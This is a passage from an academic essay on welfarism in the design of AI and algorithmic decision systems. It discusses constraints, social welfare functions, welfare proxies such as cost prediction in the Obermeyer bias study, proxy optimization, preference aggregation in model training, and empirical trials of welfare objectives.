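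Whether such a constraint is compatible with welfarism depends on why the designers adopt it. Suppose the hospital forbids its program to break promises to patients. In 100 cases, the program estimates that breaking a promise would produce a net gain of 2 units. The estimate is correct in 90 cases, but in the other 10 it omits something, and breaking the promise would cause a net loss of 30 units. Breaking all 100 promises would gain 180 units and lose 300. A welfarist should therefore support the ban, for much the same reason that Ng gives for treating some rights as sacred in practice.

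This justification depends on the program's mistakes. If better software could identify the 10 bad cases, a welfarist would have a reason to let it break the other 90 promises, unless that would damage patients' trust. Designers who would keep the ban even if trust were unaffected must think that promises matter for some reason besides welfare. The code would be the same in either case, so we have to ask designers what would persuade them to remove the ban to find out whether they are welfarists.

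The computer ethicist John Hooker, Chen's co-author, defends constraints that don't rest on welfare. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), he argues that an agent's reasons must remain consistent if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. If I lie because it is convenient, I commit myself to a policy on which everyone lies when it is convenient. But then nobody would believe the lies, and I would no longer have a reason to tell mine. Hooker also derives a duty to promote happiness from consistency, but only "subject to the other constraints of morality". Moore and Crisp have to reject constraints based on consistency, but an outcome welfarist can accept them, like the surgeon who refuses to kill one patient to save five.

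Designers could also try to include such a constraint in the value of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how to do this for the view that we ought to obey the Ten Commandments. We rank outcomes by whether people keep the commandments in them, then tell everyone to bring about the highest-ranked outcome available. The resulting view is consequentialist but not welfarist, since two outcomes with the same welfare profile can now have different values.

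Constraints also differ from penalties in that no gain in welfare can outweigh a hard constraint. If the program only subtracts 50 points for breaking a promise, a large enough gain can still justify breaking it. A welfarist who adopts a constraint because the program makes mistakes should therefore want some exception for disasters, such as a train crash after which a promised bed could save someone's life. It may be safer for a person to make that exception, because the program might wrongly classify a case as a disaster.

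### Who sets the weights

Rosenfeld and Xu define social welfare as the average of people's utilities, each multiplied by a weight. A "social planner", who may be a government or the company itself, chooses the weights. The planner can use them to help people on low incomes, for example, or members of a particular group. Giving everyone a weight of 1 is also a value judgement, because it gives the strongest claim to whoever would gain most.

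Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, ask whose goals a system should serve. A system has "direct alignment" if it pursues its operator's goals, and "social alignment" if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people using a social network. He finds that the system greatly increases political polarization, but he leaves it unchanged. The system does what Mark wants, but the polarization harms other people.

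The two kinds of alignment might coincide if the system's operator cared about everybody equally. But Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist with a wrong or outdated idea of society's preferences would become a dictator. This is a serious problem for a welfarist designer. Even if she knows exactly how well off each plan would leave people and sincerely wants to help them, her choice of *g* would still impose her own view of how much the worst-off should count.

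Korinek and Balwit also argue, citing Arrow's theorem, that society has no complete set of preferences for a system to follow. Sen's answer to Arrow was to compare people's welfare. That helps once we have a formula, but not when people disagree about the formula.

One proposal is that a system should follow only a partial ordering, consisting of the comparisons on which people generally agree. Suppose the council choosing between plans A (9, 9, 9), B (4, 16, 16) and C (0, 4, 36) also considers plan D (3, 8, 8). Utilitarians, prioritarians and supporters of leximin all agree that A and B are better than D, because each leaves everyone better off than D would, but they disagree on how to rank A, B and C. A program that followed only the agreed ranking would reject D and then need some other way to choose among the remaining three.

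Korinek and Balwit think resolving such conflicts is one of the main tasks of government. They regard human rights as a partial agreement that protects certain freedoms and leaves other questions open. For the council, this suggests that residents or their representatives should choose *g* and be able to change it later. The designers could help by showing them which plan each formula would select.

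### A proof that aligned policies exist

In 2024, Berdoz and Wattenhofer tried to show that a program could govern well by a welfarist standard. They had in mind one that sets taxes and public spending. They call such a program aligned if it always takes the actions that maximize expected future discounted social welfare, which is the expected value of

*W*₁ + *γW*₂ + *γ*²*W*₃ + …,

where *W*₁ is social welfare after the first step, *W*₂ after the second, and so on. The discount factor *γ* is less than 1, so later welfare counts for less. If each step is a year and *γ* is 0.9, welfare ten years after the first step counts for about a third as much. Berdoz and Wattenhofer justify this by saying that people prefer immediate rewards, but that is a weak reason to discount what happens to people who aren't alive yet.

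A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It is "probably approximately aligned" if, in any situation, it has a probability of at least 1 − *δ* of achieving a result within *ε* of the best possible. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a program can compute such a policy, however small *ε* is, if it has an accurate enough model of how society responds to its actions. For each action, the program uses the model to sample possible next situations. A group of people report how well off they would be in each, and the program uses the social welfare function to combine their answers. It repeats this for the actions available in those situations, up to a fixed number of steps ahead, and then picks the action with the best score.

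The proof requires the error in the model's predictions to be less than

*ε*²(1 − *γ*)⁴ / (8Δ²)

for every situation and action, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. (The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities are exactly right.) Suppose utilities vary over a range of 1 unit and *γ* is 0.9, so that Δ is 10, and we will accept a shortfall of 1. The error must then be below 0.000000125. A model this accurate never misjudges the probability of any event by more than 0.025 percentage points. If *γ* is 0.99 and we still accept a shortfall of a tenth of Δ, the limit is ten thousand times stricter.

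The sampling is just as demanding. When *γ* is 0.9, even with a perfect model and only two actions to choose from, the formulas in the proof require looking 64 steps ahead and sampling more than 700 million possible situations to estimate the immediate effect of one action. If social welfare is the average of a million residents' utilities, the program would have to question more than 999,000 of them. These numbers are enough to guarantee the result, and smaller ones might work in practice, but Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe the method as resource-intensive.

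They also assume that the population and everyone's preferences stay the same, and that people can judge a complete description of a future society. The first assumption excludes choices that affect who will exist. The theorem doesn't cover ranking by the worst-off person either, because a sample may miss that person. A program that questions 1,000 people out of a million will miss them 99.9 per cent of the time.

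Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that such a policy could be the main tool for social decisions, since it would maximize what they call "a dubious approximation of social welfare". They suggest using the same calculations to check the decisions of another system, such as one built on a language model. The check blocks any action that might lead to a situation from which even the best policy couldn't be expected to keep social welfare above a chosen floor. A welfarist can easily accept this hard constraint because it is stated in terms of welfare. But the floor applies to society as a whole. If social welfare is the average of individual welfare, the check treats a society with everyone at 5 the same as one with half the people at 0 and half at 10.

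The less accurate the model is, the more actions the check will block, and if it blocks them all, the system stops. Stopping may be the safest response when the system is considering a reckless new tax, but it is much less safe when people depend on the system for a decision. Dr Jill's patient, for example, will be at −50 if she prescribes nothing.

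## What a system measures in place of welfare

The rehabilitation clinic's program started from figures for Ivan's and Jane's welfare, 1 and 16, but no clinic can measure welfare directly. The designers have to use a proxy that the clinic's records might contain, such as what Ivan asked for, what he can afford, how many illnesses he has or what he wrote on a questionnaire.

### Choices and stated preferences

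Economists usually start with what people choose or say they prefer. This fits the desire theory of welfare, and it spares designers from deciding what is good for somebody else. But Ng, who identifies welfare with happiness, describes three ways a person's preferences can differ from what is best for that person.

The first reason a person's preferences can differ from his welfare is ignorance. A patient may choose a drug because he doesn't know about its side effects. Ng expects nearly everyone to agree that welfare should count in such cases, since the preference rests on a mistake.

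Concern for others has a similar effect, as in Ng's case of the volunteer on a fatal mission. A program that treated his choice as evidence of his own welfare would count the mission as a gain for him.

Ng classes every other divergence between preference and welfare as irrational. People often keep watching television although they admit they would be better off getting up. Others make choices when drunk or upset that they later regret. People would defend some of the preferences that Ng considers irrational. In practice, Ng would usually respect these, for liberal reasons, while still thinking that welfare is what ultimately matters.

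That last group depends on Ng's hedonism. Suppose a climber prefers a cold and frightening expedition to a pleasant holiday, knows exactly what it will be like, and never regrets going. A desire theorist sees no mistake in this choice. Designers can correct for ignorance under almost any theory of welfare, but they can't say how much of the remaining data is error until they have chosen a theory.

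We also can't compare people's welfare from their preferences alone, since even choices between gambles leave each person on a separate scale. Adler, in *Well-Being and Equity*, tries to connect these scales with "extended" preferences, an idea from Harsanyi. An extended preference ranks whole lives, such as being Ruth in one outcome and being Sam in another. Adler counts only fully informed and rational preferences, and excludes any that have no bearing on the welfare of the person living the life, so in principle the method avoids all three of Ng's problems. People may still disagree about whose life is better. Adler ranks one life at least as high as another only if everyone's extended preferences do, so a single dissenter can leave Ruth's and Sam's lives unranked.

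### Money, and what economists mean by welfarism

Willingness to pay also measures preferences, but in money, a unit that everyone shares. This makes the amounts easy to compare, though they depend on people's incomes as well as on how much they benefit. Suppose two people's welfare is the square root of their income, and a treatment would give each of them 1 extra unit of welfare. Someone with an income of 100 would pay up to 19 for it, because √81 + 1 = √100. Someone with an income of 10,000 would pay up to 199, because √9,801 + 1 = √10,000. By this measure, the same benefit counts about ten times as much when it goes to the richer person.

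Cost-benefit analysis normally adds up such amounts and gives every dollar equal weight. Adler defends it as a rough proxy for overall well-being but objects that it ignores how well-being is distributed. Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to a poor person's dollars, but they must then compare well-being between people, which using money seemed to make unnecessary.

Health economists have argued about willingness to pay under the names "welfarism" and "extra-welfarism", and neither word means quite what a philosopher would expect. Brouwer, Culyer and colleagues (2008), in *Welfarism vs. extra-welfarism*, list four tenets of conventional welfare economics:

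1. People rationally choose what they prefer.
2. They are the best judges of what contributes to their own utility, and by how much.
3. Utility comes from outcomes, not from the processes that lead to them.
4. The goodness of a situation depends only on the utility of the people in it.

Strictly, only the fourth is welfarism, but economists usually use the word for the whole set. Some relax the third, since people can care about how a decision was made. Extra-welfarists also count other things, such as health or Sen's capabilities. They may let someone other than the person affected value an outcome, give some people's needs extra weight, and compare one person's gains with another's. In practice, they often distribute care according to need, which doesn't depend on what a patient can pay.

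A philosopher could call many extra-welfarists welfarists. Someone who thinks health is good for people whether or not they want it is a list theorist about welfare, and can accept Moore and Crisp's exclusiveness thesis. An extra-welfarist rejects the philosophical view only if she thinks something matters even when it makes nobody's life go better. The list theorist does depart from the economists' version, in which each person's preferences settle what is good for that person. Ng uses clearer terms, calling a ranking based on preferences "preference welfarism" and one based on happiness "welfare welfarism".

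### Health and life satisfaction

The best-known measure of health is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. It multiplies each year of life by a number for the person's health, usually from 0 for a state no better than death to 1 for full health. Raising someone from 0.5 to 0.8 for ten years produces 3 QALYs. Researchers find the numbers by asking people to rank states of health, or gambles between them. The measure combines two theories of welfare, since it counts health, an item on the objective list, but weights it by preferences. As Brouwer and colleagues point out, those preferences needn't belong to the patients whose treatment depends on them.

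QALYs allow comparisons between people by treating a year in full health as equally valuable for everyone. This is a fair convention for a public health service, but it doesn't show that such a year adds the same amount of welfare to each person's life. A pianist and a singer who each lose a finger may lose the same number of QALYs, though the pianist has probably lost much more. QALYs can also work against disabled people. Suppose treatment would give each of two patients ten more years, and one of them uses a wheelchair and has a health score of 0.7. Saving her produces 7 QALYs, while saving the other patient produces 10. If only one could be treated, a program that maximized QALYs would choose the other patient, even if the wheelchair user's life was going just as well.

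Surveys of life satisfaction avoid that result because respondents rate their own lives. They fit theories on which welfare depends on a person's own attitude to her life, and a hedonist can use them as evidence of happiness. Brouwer and colleagues describe economists who assume that reported satisfaction rises whenever welfare does. If so, someone who moves from 7 to 8 is better off, but we don't know whether that step is as large as the one from 3 to 4, or whether Ruth's 7 equals Sam's. She may reserve 10 for the best life she can imagine, while he gives a 10 to anyone doing better than the neighbours. In a large sample such differences may cancel out if they are unrelated to what the researchers are comparing, but not if a whole group has learned to expect little, like the wife who stopped wanting a job.

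### A language model's estimate

Designers can also describe a person's situation to a language model and ask how well off that person would be under each option. They can build a theory of welfare into the question, as a hedonist would by asking about pleasure or a list theorist by asking about health and friendship. If they ask only about "well-being", the answer will reflect some mixture of the ideas in the model's training text.

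Because one model judges everybody, its estimates are nominally on a single scale, but they may not be consistent. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) tests language models on the allocation of medical care. It measures how far a model's probabilities move in a conversation where it has already made a recommendation, and compares this with its answer when it gets the case afresh. The paper concludes that how the question is set up affects what the model does. Ivan's welfare doesn't depend on whether the program has already recommended Jane, so an estimate that changes for this reason is measuring something else as well. The paper also cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that found racial and other demographic bias in earlier models' medical answers. Designers can test for both faults by changing the order of the questions or the patient's race. But even a perfectly consistent model could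 be wrong, and designers can check its estimates only against other proxies.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-documented failure of a proxy. It examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

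The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance records, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's medical costs for the following year. The system automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted their doctors to consider it if they scored above the 55th. Cost was a natural target, since sicker people generally need more care. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer also said that many data sets include cost figures and that these need no cleaning.

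The researchers had the scores, later costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They could therefore check whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same later costs, and whether they were equally ill.

Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The algorithm was therefore roughly unbiased in predicting cost, its target. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

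The explanation is that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because of this gap in cost, an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

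They then trained three new algorithms in the same way but with different targets. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients to whom each gave the highest scores:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
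| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it scored highest, and it still predicted costs reasonably well. Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, and the share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

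The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and cost, this excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Even the better target, a count of illnesses, is an imperfect measure of welfare. The health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, but someone with two conditions that a nurse can help control may gain more than someone with five that nobody can improve. The count is also only a rough guide to how well off a patient is to begin with, which matters to a prioritarian.

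### After the study

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) later applied a statistical test to the same case. It found that designers could reduce the racial disparity without making the algorithm less accurate at predicting health, but it found no evidence of this when it measured accuracy by predictions of cost. So whether fairness seems to require sacrificing accuracy can depend on which proxy defines accuracy.

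*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for choosing the least biased of several targets from a small sample. Its test on the health-cost case used only 1,024 patients. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a more general check. Designers name a quantity the algorithm should not predict, then test whether the algorithm predicts acceptable targets better than it predicts that quantity. In an admissions example, the algorithm passed when the forbidden quantity was gender but not when it was race. Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive. A hospital could use the same check to find out whether its algorithm predicts illness better than spending, but only if someone already suspects that spending is a problem.

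The US health department expanded its rules against discrimination in 2024 and narrowed them in 2026. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the department's Office for Civil Rights, explains the 2024 rule, which forbids health providers to discriminate through tools that support decisions about care. From May 2025, the rule was also to require reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs. The algorithm in the 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues used age and sex but not race, so a hospital that checked only for the listed inputs could have missed a racial gap that came from the algorithm's target. According to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), the department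 issued a final rule in 2026 under Title VI, the federal ban on racial discrimination in programmes that receive public money. Under this rule, the department stops using disparate impact to determine discrimination. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages one group, whatever its purpose, as the algorithm in the 2019 study did.

### Why optimizing a proxy widens the gap

A proxy can track welfare well in ordinary cases and fail once a program starts to maximize it. Suppose a streaming service uses hours of viewing as its proxy. One viewer's welfare for the evening is 6*h* − *h*², where *h* is the number of hours she watches. The designers have data from evenings when she watched for 1 hour or for 3, and her welfare was 5 and 9. They infer that each extra hour adds 2 units:

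| Hours | Welfare the designers predict | Actual welfare | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

A system that increased the viewer's watching time from 1 hour to 3 would improve her welfare. If it kept increasing that time to 6 hours, it would leave her welfare at 0, but the designers' estimate would still rise because it is based on viewing time. Optimization pushes a proxy towards extreme values, where the designers have the least evidence.

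The gap between measured value and welfare can also grow through chance alone. If every option would produce 10 units of welfare, but its measured value is equally likely to be 5 units too high or 5 too low, an option chosen at random has an average measured value of 10. The higher measured value of two options averages 12.5, and the highest of ten averages almost 15, because at least one of the ten is nearly always measured too high. The more options the program compares, the more it overestimates the one it picks, on average. If the options also differ in welfare, comparing more of them will still usually find better ones, so random errors are more likely to lead to disappointing results than dangerous ones.

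Systematic errors are worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict medical costs, using the artificial patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential originals. One model used 150 pieces of information about each patient. The other used only the 128 about current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. Whatever the size of the care programme, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients, even though extra information generally improves the prediction of the target, in this case medical costs.

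If two patients have the same diagnoses, the one who has spent less on care will probably spend less next year too. Her past costs therefore help predict her spending, but she may be just as ill and find it harder to see a doctor. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of models, leaving out a variable improves predictions of the true outcome if, given the model's other variables, that variable is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. When the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random error, more information generally helps.

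People may also change their behaviour to score well. Rosenfeld and Xu discuss a school that offers extra help to students it predicts will pass an exam with that help. When places are scarce, students have a reason to look suitable, and some are better at this than others. The prediction also leaves out how much each student would benefit from passing.

### Preferences as a target for AI alignment

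Developers of language models often train them on people's preferences between answers. Rosenfeld and Xu say the purpose of this training is to improve users' welfare, and mention newer research that replaces a single reward score with several objectives.

Ng's three divergences all apply here. Someone may prefer a confident medical answer because she can't tell that it is wrong, or a flattering answer that she wishes she had not wanted. The third divergence, concern for others, needs different treatment. Ng excludes it to avoid double counting, but if developers consult only users, other people's welfare may affect the model only through the users' concern for them.

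Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, writes the gap as a formula. A "delegate" is a system that chooses on someone's behalf, and its divergence is

*D* = *U* − *W*,

where *U* is the value that the delegate's objective assigns to an outcome and *W* is the welfare of the person it acts for. The two must be on the same scale. When one delegate works through another, the gaps add up. Suppose an outcome gives a user 6 units of welfare, the company's objective values it at 8, and the model that the company trained values it at 11. The company contributes 2 units to the final divergence and the training another 3.

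A system that influences what people want can make the problem harder to see, because it could satisfy every preference its users have after giving them preferences that are easy to satisfy. Perrier argues that satisfying a preference someone else induced is less good for a person than satisfying one she formed herself. This is plausible, and Parfit's example of an addictive drug supports it. If Perrier is right, designers need to know where preferences came from as well as whether they were satisfied.

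### Whose welfare is counted

Every social welfare function needs a list of individuals, and welfarism by itself doesn't supply one. Adler holds that moral reasoning involves a concern for human interests, and he assumes a fixed population of people. Ng leaves open whether the function should include animals, though his axioms are about all sentient beings.

Changing the list of whose welfare counts can reverse a decision. Suppose a hospital's purchasing program could switch to cheaper eggs, and the savings would raise patients' welfare by 30 units in total. If the switch also lowers the welfare of each of 1,000 hens by 0.1 units, the change is worth +30 when the program counts only people and −70 when it also counts the hens. A welfarist who thinks that hens have welfare can't leave them out just because they aren't customers. Measuring hens' welfare is harder, since they can't pay or answer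 a survey. The designers would have to rely on the hens' health and on what they choose when given options.

Perrier makes the list of those whose welfare counts an explicit part of an economic model. The model includes humans automatically and assigns every other entity to one of four categories. Tools and delegates have no welfare that counts. "Agents" count because they act as self-directed decision-makers in the economy, and "welfare subjects" count on grounds such as sentience, whatever their economic role. Animals could belong in the last category, though Perrier is mainly concerned with AI systems. An allocation that can't be improved under one assignment of categories may be improvable under another, so economists can't call a market efficient until they have decided who counts.

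Perrier doesn't claim that any current AI system is conscious or has welfare, and notes that a system may be very good at making decisions without having either. The "agent" category is harder for a welfarist to accept, because being self-directed doesn't show that anything can go well or badly for the system. Mogensen suggests that autonomous beings might merit respect even without welfare, which is a more natural reason to include them but not a welfarist one. If some AI systems do have welfare, their reports will be a poor proxy for it, since developers can train a model to say that it is content.

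## What trials of welfare objectives have found

Despite these measurement problems, researchers have built many programs with a welfare objective. In the 2000s, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built an early one, named Jeremy after Bentham, to advise people which act would produce the most pleasure. For each act, the user entered the people it would affect, how much pleasure or displeasure each would feel, from 2 to −2, and how likely this was. "Very likely" counted as 0.8, "somewhat likely" as 0.5 and "not very likely" as 0.2. Jeremy multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the results. Suppose that telling a friend the truth is very likely to upset her a little and somewhat likely to please her sister a great deal. The act scores (0.8 × −1) + (0.5 × 2) = 0.2, so Jeremy would recommend it over saying nothing, which scores 0.

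Jeremy's users supplied all the difficult judgements, so the program tested only whether a machine could do the arithmetic. Later programs do much harder calculations, but success in maximizing a welfare function is not evidence that the function is morally right. The same methods could maximize the misanthrope's function, which ranks outcomes higher the more miserable everyone is.

### Welfare in prediction and taxation

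Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, added a welfare measure to the training of predictive models. Most research on fair algorithms at the time tried to make some benefit equal between people or groups. Heidari and colleagues thought this ignored the overall amount of benefit. Suppose one model gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. An equality measure would rank the first model higher, although four people do better under the second and the other loses only 0.02.

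Their measure is the average of *b*^*α*, where *b* is a person's benefit and *α* is between 0 and 1. They justify it by imagining someone who dislikes risk and must choose a model without knowing which of the five people she will be. If *α* is ½, the first model scores 0.89 and the second 1.00, so she chooses the second. Leximin ranks the first model higher because its worst-off person gets a benefit of 0.8, compared with 0.78 under the second.

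Heidari and colleagues then trained models to predict as accurately as possible while keeping this average above a chosen floor. They used one dataset on criminal defendants and another on crime in different communities. For defendants, a correct prediction was worth 1, a mistake in the person's favour 1.5, and a mistake against the person 0. Raising the floor made the models less accurate, and the loss was larger when *α* was smaller. It also reduced inequality in benefits and narrowed the gap in error rates between racial groups. The link with inequality is partly mathematical, because when two distributions have the same average benefit, the welfare measure always ranks them in the same order as a standard index of inequality.

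If the program maximizes this measure alone, it gives everyone the favourable prediction. That is absurd as a policy for criminal justice, and it happens because the measure includes benefits to defendants but leaves out anyone they might harm. Accuracy therefore has to stand in for everybody else's interests. The experiment shows that designers can add a particular formula to ordinary training, and roughly how much accuracy they lose by doing so, but it doesn't test whether welfare is all that matters.

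Lily Hu and Yiling Chen showed in 2020 that a stricter fairness constraint can leave every group worse off. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another, and a regulator then requires equal rates. The bank could comply by approving 30 from each. Rosenfeld and Xu make the related complaint that fairness constraints can equalize benefits but can't represent how large they are overall. Hu and Chen's result comes closer than the other trials to testing a moral claim, because it shows that a popular alternative to welfare can require levelling down. But someone who thinks equal treatment matters in itself could accept some levelling down, as egalitarians do.

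The AI Economist, a project that Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce published in 2020, used reinforcement learning to set taxes in a simulated economy. Workers gathered materials, traded and built houses, while a planning program adjusted income tax rates and learned from the results. Its objective was equality multiplied by productivity, and its policies scored 16 per cent higher on this measure than those based on a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. However, the workers were also learning programs, and the objective measured the total and distribution of income, which is only a proxy for welfare.

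### Learning the formula from people's judgements

All these designers chose a formula themselves. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues asked whether a program could instead infer one from an official's past decisions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, closing schools was better for medically vulnerable people and arguably much worse for students and parents, so each decision to close them gives some evidence of how officials weighed the interests of these groups.

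The method assumes that the official ranks options by a power mean, the family of formulas that Berdoz and Wattenhofer use. It estimates the mean's exponent *q* and each person's weight. Even one decision narrows the possibilities. If a council that weights everyone equally chooses plan B over plans A and C, its *q* can't be high enough to favour C or low enough to favour A. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons the program needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of people if the weights are known, and slightly faster than the number of people if they aren't.

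Pardeshi and colleagues tested their program with data from a US charity that distributes donated food. An earlier project had estimated how 18 donors, volunteers, recipients and staff valued the possible destinations for a donation, given facts such as travel time and local poverty. Pardeshi and colleagues picked an exponent and weights, generated judgements from them, added random errors, and checked whether the program could recover the exponent and weights. Its estimates became more accurate with more data and fewer errors. One of the exponents was 2.72, which favours people who are already well off, so the method doesn't require an attractive formula.

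The program can find an exponent that fits an official's choices even if the official isn't a welfarist. For example, if the council chose plan B only to keep a promise, the program would still find an exponent that fit the choice. The trial shows that a program can learn a formula when one exists.

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked the public directly. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov put their questions to 2,068 adults, a representative sample of the UK population. Respondents considered life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. They were to suppose that raising someone from 2 to 3 was worth 100, and then say how much each higher step was worth, from 0 to 100. The median answers were:

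| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

Layard and Oparina fitted a formula in which the value of an extra unit of satisfaction is proportional to *U*^(−*α*), where *U* is the person's present level. A utilitarian has an *α* of 0, and a larger *α* gives more priority to the worse off. They estimated *α* at 0.48, which is close to ranking outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's satisfaction. This could matter in practice because life satisfaction is an implicit objective in the British Treasury's rules for appraising policies, and appraisals of this kind usually count a one-point gain equally whatever the person's present level.

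About a fifth of respondents said the question made no sense to them at all, and their answers gave an *α* of −0.10, which slightly favours the better off. Among those who found it completely clear, *α* was 0.61. Layard and Oparina reasonably suggest that 0.48 may therefore be too low.

The estimates also depend heavily on the method. Cooper and colleagues asked 300 UK adults to choose between gambles over levels of life satisfaction. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, their results make raising someone from 8 to 10 worth between about 2 and 13, depending on how one combines the answers. Layard and Oparina's figure is above 50. Fitting the same formula to Cooper and colleagues' results gives an *α* of roughly 1.8 to 3.3. A council that used any *α* in that range would choose plan A, while one that used Layard and Oparina's estimate would choose plan B. One possible reason is that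 choices between gambles also reflect how people feel about risk, a point Sen and Weymark made against Harsanyi.

Even perfectly clear answers might not show that the public is prioritarian. The survey told respondents to use their own understanding of each level, so someone who thinks that going from 2 to 3 improves a life more than going from 9 to 10 could give the median answers and still be a utilitarian. Layard and Oparina assume that the steps are equal and cite some evidence, such as that people's answers vary by similar amounts at every point on the scale when they retake the survey. This supports the assumption only weakly, since people could be equally consistent about unequal steps.

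Layard and Oparina say that how egalitarian the function should be is an ethical question with no scientific answer. Their survey can still provide a different kind of reason for using a formula. If a government adopts the square root because most citizens accept a similar formula, it is not imposing an official's private view.

### Combining many people's preferences

Developers who train a language model on human feedback usually pool different people's preferences without choosing a formula for combining them. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) work out how different ways of combining preferences affect each person. They measure a person's welfare by how much better the model's choices are for her than random choices.

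For example, suppose a model can answer a request in two ways. Ann and Bob each prefer answer X by 1 unit, and Cal prefers answer Y by 5. If the model gives Y with probability *p*, Cal's welfare is 5 × (*p* − ½), and Ann and Bob's is ½ − *p* each:

| Rule | Chance of Y | Ann and Bob, each | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | +0.50 | −2.50 | −1.50 |
| One person at random decides | ⅓ | +0.17 | −0.83 | −0.50 |
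| Greatest total, but nobody loses more than 0.25 | ¾ | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| Greatest total | 1 | −0.50 | +2.50 | +1.50 |

Maximizing total welfare gives people a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Ann, for example, could get her way by saying that she preferred X by 10 units. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that letting a randomly chosen person decide removes this incentive, as does voting separately on each choice the model will face. Their main theorem makes the greatest total easier to find by reducing the problem to maximizing a linear function, even with limits on how much anyone may lose. The theorem holds if people's preferences are linear in the features the model uses.

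They apply these rules to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and runaway trolleys. But the people who say which patient should get a kidney are usually not among the patients. Adding up their opinions maximizes the satisfaction of the people consulted, which may be far from maximizing the welfare of the people who need kidneys. Ng would object for the same reason that he leaves people's concern for others out of a social welfare function. The work compares formulas for settling disagreements, and a non-welfarist could use it just as well as a welfarist.

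*Who Should We Listen to More?* and a second engineering paper use welfare functions at other stages. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers whose preferences developers should ask for when they can ask only a limited number of questions. It proves that if the formula gives enough priority to the worst off, maximizing welfare means doing as well as possible by the person the model serves worst, whatever positive weights the developers give to different people. (The proof assumes that only one set of questions does this.)

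*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) presents an algorithm that repeatedly distributes a limited resource without knowing beforehand how much each person will benefit. It gives everyone a turn, forms an optimistic estimate of each person's benefit, and then sets the chances of receiving the resource to maximize a welfare function. After each round it observes how much the recipients gained and revises its estimates. The function applies to each person's expected benefit, so the algorithm can favour a lottery. If one person would gain 9 and another 4, maximizing the sum of the square roots of their expected benefits gives the first a 69 per cent chance, while maximizing the plain sum always gives the resource to the first.

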